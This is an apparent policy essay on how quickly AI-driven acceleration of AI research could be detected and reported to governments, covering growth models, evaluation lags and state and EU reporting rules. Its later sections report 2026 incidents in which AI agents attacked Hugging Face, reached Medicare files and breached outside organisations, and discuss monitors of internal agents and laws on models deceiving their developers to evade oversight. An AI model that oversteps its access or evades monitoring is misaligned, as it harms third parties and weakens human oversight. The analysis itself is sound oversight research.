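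Whether they would depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution, σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what explosive growth requires for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing chips and the condition is λ > β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share of the research effort must exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and explosive growth is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since it would let human researchers alone cause an explosion.

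Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a lot more computing power per employee. Measured by raw computing power, they did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. But frontier models also grew enormously, so a test at the frontier in 2024 took far more computing than one in 2016. When Whitfill and Wu instead count the near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

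The two versions give opposite answers, and the data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, are too thin to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but a change in the true ratio over time could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of R&D compute and experiments took the rest. The favourable estimate of 2.58 also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 reverses the favourable answer.

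Researchers already run small experiments and extrapolate from them, and Chan and colleagues think more R&D could plausibly improve the method. Optimists about acceleration argue that this gets around the bottleneck, but Whitfill and Wu show algebraically that it does so only if researchers keep getting better at extrapolating as models grow. More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck either, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Josephson, reports University of Chicago research finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

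Progress that depends on scale also complicates the estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stop improving with a fixed stock of chips. But they add that companies may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and that a company with a fixed stock might look for a different kind, as academic labs with small budgets already do.

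Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a reply that is more useful for setting thresholds. He calculates that with a mild bottleneck, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. This rules out infinite growth but not a 10x endpoint. By the same formula, if computing and labour have equal weight, σ must be below about 0.77 to keep the pace under 10x and below about 0.61 to keep it under 3x. So chips could prevent an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense and a government could still run out of time. The pace would approach its ceiling more slowly than the table suggests, which adds some months.

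If computing were a stronger bottleneck, progress would slow instead of accelerating. An automatically generated summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article gives computing about two thirds of the weight in research, with σ at 1. Those values cut the effective returns to a third, which lowers the central r from 1.39 to 0.46.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have responded by training models on their own successful attempts at problems. This works where a computer can check answers quickly, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI R&D. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks. AI could therefore improve at an accelerating pace in AI research but slowly in fields like biology, and coding benchmarks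 would then overstate its progress in those fields.

### Waiting for the next model

On the central estimate, the pace rises from 5x to 10x in 1.9 months, but a large training run can take three months or more. If AI researchers improve mainly when a new model replaces the old one, that entire rise would have to happen during a single run.

Ord's analysis concerns this problem. He calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it decides whether growth can become infinite. Within any finite period, a process with a minimum generation time can complete only a finite number of loops. Each loop adds a finite amount, so the total is finite as well, however large the gain per loop. To reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. (Ord also writes r for 1 + λ − β, which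 is a different quantity from λ/β. With Chan and colleagues' parameters the two happen to be almost equal.)

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But these quick loops cover a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and he expects their gains to run out unless the model itself improves. Designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades.

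Progress could still become very fast even if generation time has a lower limit. Ord expects an explosion to begin at the steady rate of growth that human researchers can manage, then speed up as AI takes over and generations become shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth might settle at a new steady rate, perhaps a very high one, until it approaches some ceiling on what the software can do. He points out that running the human trajectory ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

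Suppose that every improvement has to wait for a new three-month generation. The first generation advances at today's pace, and each later one improves by an amount that depends on the quality of the software at its start. By arithmetic that again uses the central parameters, the pace passes 2x in the sixth generation and reaches 10x in the eleventh, between months 30 and 33. Going from 2x to 10x takes about 15 months, roughly twice as long as on the smooth curve.

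That is a lot of extra time, but a company may not have to wait for full training runs. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can repeatedly improve an existing model after its main training, and that more efficient training gets a model to a given level sooner. They have no direct evidence of how far either can go. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report separate generation times for pretraining and later training. If the generation time falls from three months to three weeks, most of the extra time disappears, and officials should probably know.

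### Before full automation

The model begins when AI has replaced the human researchers, and today's feedback is weaker than the feedback it assumes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback without assuming full automation. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, acceleration sustains itself.

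The growth model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of about 1. The relationship between training compute and the index implies that the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. To meet the condition, each extra point on the index must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

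The actual gain seems to be about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

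This is only partly reassuring, because the result depends on a return to research of 1. The requirement falls from 15% to 11% if r = 1.39, and to 8% if r = 1.9, which the 9% estimate would already exceed. These substitutions are approximate, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing as well as labour among the research inputs. They also believe the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

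There is also evidence against an early explosion. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1% of speed-up costing an estimated $2,500 or so. If this holds more widely, buying more labour from current AI models won't start an explosion, and acceleration will require better models.

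While people still do some of the work, they also limit how fast the rest can go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ, which is below 1, now measures how far one research task can stand in for another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is 0. Automating half of them then at most doubles research capacity, automating three quarters at most quadruples it, and automating 90% allows a tenfold increase. With σ at 0.5, automating half already allows a fourfold increase. The ceiling rises steeply near the end, when the last few human tasks are holding up everything else.

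Partial automation therefore adds time that the table leaves out. In the table, the pace reaches 2x nine and a half months after full automation. But a company might reach 2x with AI doing half or two thirds of the work, well before full automation, which is where the model starts. The time from there to 3x would depend largely on how quickly the company automates the remaining tasks. If that takes a year, a government that acts on a reading of 2x has most of that year, rather than the 3.2 months the formula gives. Companies might also keep people in the process longer than necessary because of regulation or slow adoption.

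The extra time comes before full automation, and some of it is taken from the time afterwards. If a company is already working at a 3x pace when it reaches full automation, the central estimate is that it will reach a 10x pace 4.4 months later, instead of 17 months later.

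## How long does it take for an evaluation to show the change?

On the central estimate of the growth model, the pace goes from 2x to 3x in 3.2 months. An ordinary testing schedule can use up all of that time before anybody has a result. The evaluation delay has four parts:

- the wait until the next test, which is half the testing interval on average and the whole interval at worst
- the time it takes to run the test and analyse the results
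- the gap between measured and true ability, which becomes a delay when a system has a capability for some time before any test picks it up
- the averaging period, because nobody can call a doubling "sustained", as Anthropic's 2x line requires, after one good month

Suppose a company tests every three months, takes a month to analyze the results, and judges its pace by the average of the previous three months. Assume for now that the test is accurate. If the pace rises steadily, the three-month average passes 2x a month and a half after the true pace does. The next test typically comes another month and a half later, and the analysis takes a month, so the total delay is about four months. The delay is longer if "sustained" means the pace must stay above 2x for three whole months.

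| Rule and timing | Averaging | Wait | Analysis | Total | True pace when the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average passes 2x, typical wait | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 1 month | 4 months | 3.5x |
| Three-month average passes 2x, longest wait | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1 month | 5.5 months | 4.8x |
| Pace stays above 2x for three months, typical wait | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1 month | 5.5 months | 4.8x |
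| Pace stays above 2x for three months, longest wait | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month | 7 months | 7.6x |

The schedule is invented, and the last column is calculated from the growth model's central parameters. Even in the best of these cases, the company is already beyond 3x when it learns that it has passed 2x.

### Waiting for the next test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. Some tie evaluations to events. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities. OpenAI's policy covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address, including agents used only inside the company if they are a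 big enough advance. Other policies, and two sets of government rules, set a maximum interval between evaluations.

| Policy or rule | Longest interval | What can prompt an earlier test or report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements | A fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Naver | Three months | A sixfold rise in performance |
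| Microsoft | Six months | Pre-training, or a coming deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | Six months, for a company's most capable models on the market | Grounds to think the safety justification no longer holds |
| California's SB 53 | Three months or another reasonable schedule, for risks from internal use | Deployment of a new or substantially changed frontier model |

The European and Californian intervals apply to reports, so they limit the wait for a test only indirectly.

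Testing at fixed intervals works less well as AI accelerates, because more progress happens between tests. At 3x, six months contain a year and a half of ordinary progress. A trigger based on progress adjusts automatically. One example is testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and the number of chips stays the same, that rise takes nine months at the ordinary pace but three at 3x. Naver's policy has both kinds of trigger, which seems sensible, though someone then has to keep measuring progress between tests.

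Companies can also allow for the wait with a safety buffer, by setting the alarm below the capability level that matters. Anthropic's old policy was to check whether a model was far enough below a capability threshold for the existing protections to remain adequate. But effective compute could rise almost fourfold before the next full test, so a buffer smaller than that might have run out. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve the same purpose, but outsiders can't tell from the phrase "marginally earlier" how much progress they allow for.

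Anthropic has since replaced its rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover internal models if the company determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has a section on Risk Reports. The first two reports came out in February and August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. The share of R&D that Claude leads rose to 26%, and almost all of that rise happened between the two reports. Anthropic's staff could presumably see it happening, but a reader who relied on the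 Risk Reports would have missed it until it was over.

### Running the test

According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for developers of the most advanced models), comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. If the model is close to a threshold, evaluators look for the specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. They need longer if the first findings call for deeper investigation, more experts or a simulation of the whole threat.

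These times start when the evaluators receive a finished candidate. Testing an early-stage model may reveal little before fine-tuning, so a capability can be developing for months before it is useful to test for it. The Forum's times also apply to tests of what a model can do, whereas finding out whether research has become faster requires data on how people and AI systems work together. One month is therefore more than enough for a capability test but could be too short for measuring a speed multiple.

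Recent cases took somewhat longer from start to finish. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. Some of that time may have gone into deciding what to publish, and Anthropic may have had the result before 8 May, so part of it may count as reporting delay.

On the same day in May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not cover the model METR had tested in March.

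Anthropic published its 26% figure for August on 17 September (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026, same date). The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how the company arrived at it (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 items. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The July records were seven to eleven weeks old on publication day. Claude's share had risen by about four percentage points a month on average since February, so the published figure was probably already too low.

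### When the test misses the change

Evaluators use prompts, tools and extra training to get the best performance out of a model, a process called elicitation. If they do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. OpenAI's policy treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, for example when their questions have leaked into the training data, but this causes false alarms instead of delays.

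Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this gap into a lag. Their model puts danger on a single scale. A system's true level is y, the threshold is y*, and the tests at each level u have a sensitivity r(u), which is the rate at which they detect that the system has reached that level. A test for more danger than the system is capable of always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The probability that they have not yet noticed the crossing is

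exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y* to y

This probability shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, and it shrinks faster if the tests just above the threshold are good. Bova and colleagues define the lag as the time from the true crossing to the first estimate above the threshold. They average the lag over only the cases in which evaluators notice the crossing, and calculate the chance of a missed crossing separately.

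In their illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, with the threshold at 5. With sensitive tests, the expected lag is 0.5 steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it is 1.5 steps, and the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for danger levels above 6. The sensitive tests still do fairly well, but the weaker set now misses the crossing 40% of the time. Its expected lag falls to 1.27 steps because the average excludes misses, many of which would have been late detections. A planner who looked only at the average lag would think the tests had improved.

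In this model, if the threshold lies beyond the range that evaluators test well, they miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with the better set of tests. A lower threshold gives them more chances to notice. This favours working backward from the endpoint, which always puts the warning below it, but the model leaves out the downside of a low threshold because it has no false alarms.

Bova and colleagues also simulate how evaluators build up their tests over time. When nobody knows how quickly capabilities will grow, evaluators may spend a limited budget on tests close to the current estimate of capabilities. That estimate is usually too low, so the next tests aim too low as well, and the error accumulates. Evaluators who rely heavily on past trends also recognise a turning point late. If they instead spend everything on tests at the threshold, they can't see capabilities approaching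 it and may conclude that there is plenty of time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. They add that starting late costs more, because evaluators must build the same tests in less time and with less idea of where to aim them.

In the simulation of competition between developers, investment in new tests starts high and falls quickly as developers hurry to release their systems. The early tests remain accurate for a while, and their estimates even improve. Then the systems become too capable for the tests to measure accurately, a large error appears just past the threshold, and evaluators have very little chance of detecting the crossing. The simulation shows that a good record up to the threshold is weak evidence that the tests will work beyond it. The fall in investment is an assumption based on earlier models of technology races, not a result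 of the simulation.

The numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer real sensitivities from the published evaluations of METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The lag is also measured in AI progress rather than months, so if progress becomes twice as fast and the tests stay equally sensitive, the lag lasts half as many months. Acceleration lengthens this part of the delay only if the people who build the tests can't keep up, which seems quite likely if progress becomes five times as fast.

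### One good model or a new trend

Mythos Preview also shows why the averaging period is hard to avoid. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the model's benchmark scores, argues that Anthropic appears to have made half a year's normal progress in two months, which taken at face value is three times the normal rate. But the essay leaves open whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, and one model isn't enough to tell.

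In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd has the same doubt about a run of strong results on tasks where AI works independently. He writes that these results amount to a single data point and might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that companies can't sustain.

Testing more often doesn't help much, because new evidence comes only with each new model. If a company finishes a major model every three months, getting evidence from three in a row takes at least six months. The discrepancy between Anthropic's benchmarks and Epoch AI's was still unresolved in August, five months after METR tested Mythos Preview.

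### Longer tasks

The delay may grow as AI systems take on longer tasks, because skilled people have to do each task to show how long it takes. METR's current tasks already give no reliable measurement above 16 hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons with people are slow and expensive because they require recruiting experts, designing rules for how the experts work with AI, and running parallel trials on matching tasks. Results also vary with participants' skill, so it is difficult to compare one year's trial with the next.

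Suppose evaluators want 30 tasks of 160 hours each, with three people attempting every task. That is 14,400 hours, or seven to eight years of work for one person. Even if they hired everybody at once, the trial would take a month. They can run it before the model exists, but only if they guess correctly which tasks they will need.

The AI side of the test can be slow as well. An agent may write code far faster than a person, but a task that includes training a model for two weeks still takes at least two weeks. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel to get a reliable success rate, but the computing power becomes expensive. Short tests avoid this delay, but models soon get nearly everything right on them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so those tests could no longer measure improvement.

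### Could internal logs show it in days?

Companies can see what their own AI agents are doing without waiting for a test. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but would be neither practical nor socially acceptable for human researchers.

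A company could use the same logs to track each day how much research the agents do, how much computing power they use, and how often people have to step in. The wait would almost disappear, and the analysis could take only days, since Anthropic has already automated the rating of tasks. An evaluation delay of a week or less looks achievable for an indicator such as the share of R&D that AI leads.

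A change in a speed multiple is much harder to detect. Anthropic's monitors look for dangerous actions and don't measure progress. Logs record activity, but twice as many experiments may not produce twice as much improvement, and the improvement becomes visible only when the company trains a better model. Having Claude rate its own share of the work is also circular, and outsiders would need access to the underlying records to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its employees.

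Logs are probably most useful for deciding when to test. If they show a sharp rise in the work that agents complete alone, the company can run an unscheduled evaluation instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. If the logs take a week, the test two weeks and the analysis a week, the result would arrive four weeks after the pace passed 2x. The true pace would by then be about 2.2x on the growth model's central estimate, compared with 3.5x under the quarterly schedule. However, the company would have to raise the alarm before it could show that the speed-up was sustained, and some alarms would be false.

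## How long does it take for a government to be told?

A company that spots a change in its research pace within four weeks still has to tell the government. How long that takes depends largely on whether a rule requires the company to report.

Four texts set deadlines for telling a government: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315; and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The state laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect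 on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The European code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

All four treat incidents separately from ongoing risks. Companies have days to report an incident, but the state laws let them wait about three months between reports on the risks of their internal AI use.

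### Deadlines for incidents

| Rule | Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours |
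| SB 315 (Illinois) | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code | The European AI Office | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three state laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

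When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. New York's law gives two possible starting points and doesn't specify which applies when they differ. A company that investigates for three weeks before formally concluding that an incident occurred could argue that its 72 hours began at the end of the investigation. Illinois kept only the "reasonable belief" test, which leaves less room for this argument. California's period starts at "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. None of these laws counts the time before a company notices an incident, so a company that overlooks one for two months and reports it the day after noticing has met the deadline.

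The European limits come from two summaries of the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the range of 2 to 15 days for the initial report. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

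The state laws share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

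A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, but the state definition doesn't count it as a critical safety incident if it hasn't yet hurt anyone. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach seems to fit such a theft better. A threefold speed-up in research meets none of the four state criteria, however important it is.

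### Reports every three months

Large developers also have to send the state agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. All three state laws require this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose that other schedule itself if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to it.

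These summaries are the main legal channel through which a state could learn about a company's internal AI research. But the company decides what its assessments cover, and it sends the summaries without the underlying data. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that neither California nor New York has a way to check whether the summaries are accurate. Illinois, whose law came after their paper, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted material, but its job is to check compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency and risk summaries. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. An annual audit could reveal that a company had left things out of its summaries, but probably long after officials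 needed the information.

A report may also go no further than the office that receives it. For this calculation, the responsible official is one who can start a response, and a state emergency office can't negotiate an international agreement. SB 53 allows but doesn't require the office or the attorney general to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and it sets no deadline for doing so. They must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing anything on. This provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use, which the office has to restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois's law has the same pattern, but New York's expressly lets the office share the summaries with other government bodies.

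### Would faster research set off a report?

Suppose a company's research pace triples in six months because AI agents have taken over most of the work. The company has had no accidents and uses its best model only internally.

Neither the incident rules nor the transparency report requirements apply. The state laws require those reports when a company deploys a new model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. The company must have a published framework that covers risks from internal use, and it must review its safety measures when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". It might refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Illinois later copied the word without defining it.

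That leaves the quarterly summary, where the company would have to mention the speed-up only if it treated faster research as part of a catastrophic risk in its assessment. A careful company might do so, reasoning that people who can't keep up with their own AI systems are more likely to lose control of them. Another company could assess the usual dangers from weapons and cyberattacks, find no change, and send a truthful summary without mentioning the speed-up.

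Kwon and Casper describe a related problem with gradual change. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's capabilities may be substantially different, but no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. AI research agents are likely to improve similarly, so the company may never have a launch day that prompts it to consider informing the government.

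The state laws make companies comply with their own frameworks, but don't require those frameworks to include an acceleration threshold. If a company's framework included one at 2x or 5x, ignoring it would break the law in California and New York. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. A company could also change its threshold if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

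An employee might warn the government instead. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the acceleration had created such a danger, and a chart showing that research had become three times as fast might not be enough.

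The European rules come closest to covering the speed-up. The code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One of its examples is a material change in how the company develops models, if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will lead to unacceptable risks. Handing most research to AI agents is a material change. If that led the company to update its framework, it would have to give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The company must also estimate in the framework when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier any of them has reached. If that date suddenly moved from three years away to one, the AI Office could infer that something had sped up.

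This route still depends on the company's judgement at each step. The company decides whether the risks will become unacceptable, and the five-day deadline starts only once it has finished revising the document. The code suggests scheduling lighter tests by factors such as training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. Its examples don't include the pace of research, though a company could add it.

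It also isn't certain that the code covers models that never leave the company. Kwon and Casper think it covers most of them, because the AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a recital says that a general-purpose model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that accelerating commercial model development shouldn't qualify, though they add that important boundaries remain untested. They also expect regulators to see mainly the high-level framework for internal models, because the code ties detailed model reports to placement on the market. This seems inconsistent with the recital, since a model that counts as placed on the market should presumably need a detailed report.

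Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal R&D or don't specify which indicators companies must report. The state laws mostly have the second problem. They mention internal use repeatedly but would not have required Anthropic to report that AI led 26% of its R&D. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standardised reporting of measures such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also want companies to report how they decide to broaden the internal use of AI researchers.

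New York may be able to require a quarterly figure for research speed without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples concern incidents, safety protocols and frameworks, but the list is explicitly open-ended. Nobody has yet tested whether it could cover research speed.

A company could report a few indicators that it already tracks with little effort, but broader requirements could cause problems. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that in AI research the same activity can be an experiment and an operational use at once, so a badly drawn rule could burden ordinary research. A requirement to report every productivity gain would also give an agency more numbers than it could review.

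### Delays in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long news takes to reach a government in practice. The day counts below are calculated from public dates. The counts for Anthropic and Google are ranges because only the month of the original event is public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the news came out | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent reached files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
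| Anthropic's models breached outside organisations | From April | 30 July, in a public disclosure | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| An incident at Google | May | September, when Google confirmed it | 93 to 152 days |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | July, in OpenAI's first public account | 7 to 20 days |

Only the Hugging Face case clearly separates the time to notice from the time to tell. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company found on 20 July, seven to nine days after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its first account before the end of the month, so it told the public within 11 days of that finding.

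Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. An attack has a victim who may notice it and complain, but nobody outside a company is hurt on the day its research becomes twice as fast. If the developer doesn't report the speedup, there may be no one else to raise the alarm.

In the Medicare case, the 84 days are the sum of the evaluation delay and the time OpenAI took to tell the Australian government. If OpenAI noticed the access within a week, it took another eleven weeks to tell the government, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would help. If it found the access in September while reviewing old records, nearly all of the 84 days were evaluation delay, and only better monitoring would help.

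Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic may have searched its records for similar cases after learning of this, which would mean that most of the three or four months passed before it noticed the problem, but this is only a guess from the dates. Google's confirmation is even less informative, because a company can tell a government privately long before it confirms something in public. For both companies, the public date is the latest that officials could have heard, so the reporting delay may have been shorter.

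The reporting laws might not have made much difference. The state definition would cover an incident only if it caused death, injury or damage on the scale of $1 billion, or if a model had deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. Even then, California's law would have required a report about Australian health records to go to an emergency office in California. New York's 72-hour rule wasn't yet in force.

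These are also incidents, and companies might report a finding about research speed faster or more slowly. A company may hold back news of a breach while its lawyers work out who is liable and its engineers fix the vulnerability. A speed-up involves no such liability, and companies sometimes like to announce their progress. But a sudden lead over rivals is valuable commercial information, and a company that expects a government to respond by pausing its work has a strong reason to delay telling it.

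Four cases can't give a typical delay either. Long delays make news, while a report that quietly reached an official within two days might never become public, so the table may overstate the typical delay. But it also leaves out incidents that companies never noticed or never disclosed, whose delays are still growing, and this biases it the other way. Outsiders can't tell which bias is larger.

### How much the pace changes in the meantime

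The delay matters to a planner because the pace keeps rising until the official hears. The next table shows how much further it rises, using the growth model's central estimate. Time starts on the day the pace passes 2x, and each reporting delay is added to each of the two evaluation delays worked out earlier, four months for quarterly testing and four weeks for a test prompted by internal logs. All the figures are calculated from the published parameters. The rows for 72 hours and 15 days are hypothetical, since those deadlines don't apply to a speed-up.

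| Reporting delay | True pace when the official hears, after a four-month evaluation | After a four-week evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 3.5x | 2.2x |
| 15 days | 3.8x | 2.3x |
| Quarterly summary, typical wait (1.5 months) | 4.8x | 2.7x |
| 84 days, as in the Medicare case | 6.9x | 3.3x |
| Quarterly summary, longest wait (3 months) | 7.6x | 3.4x |

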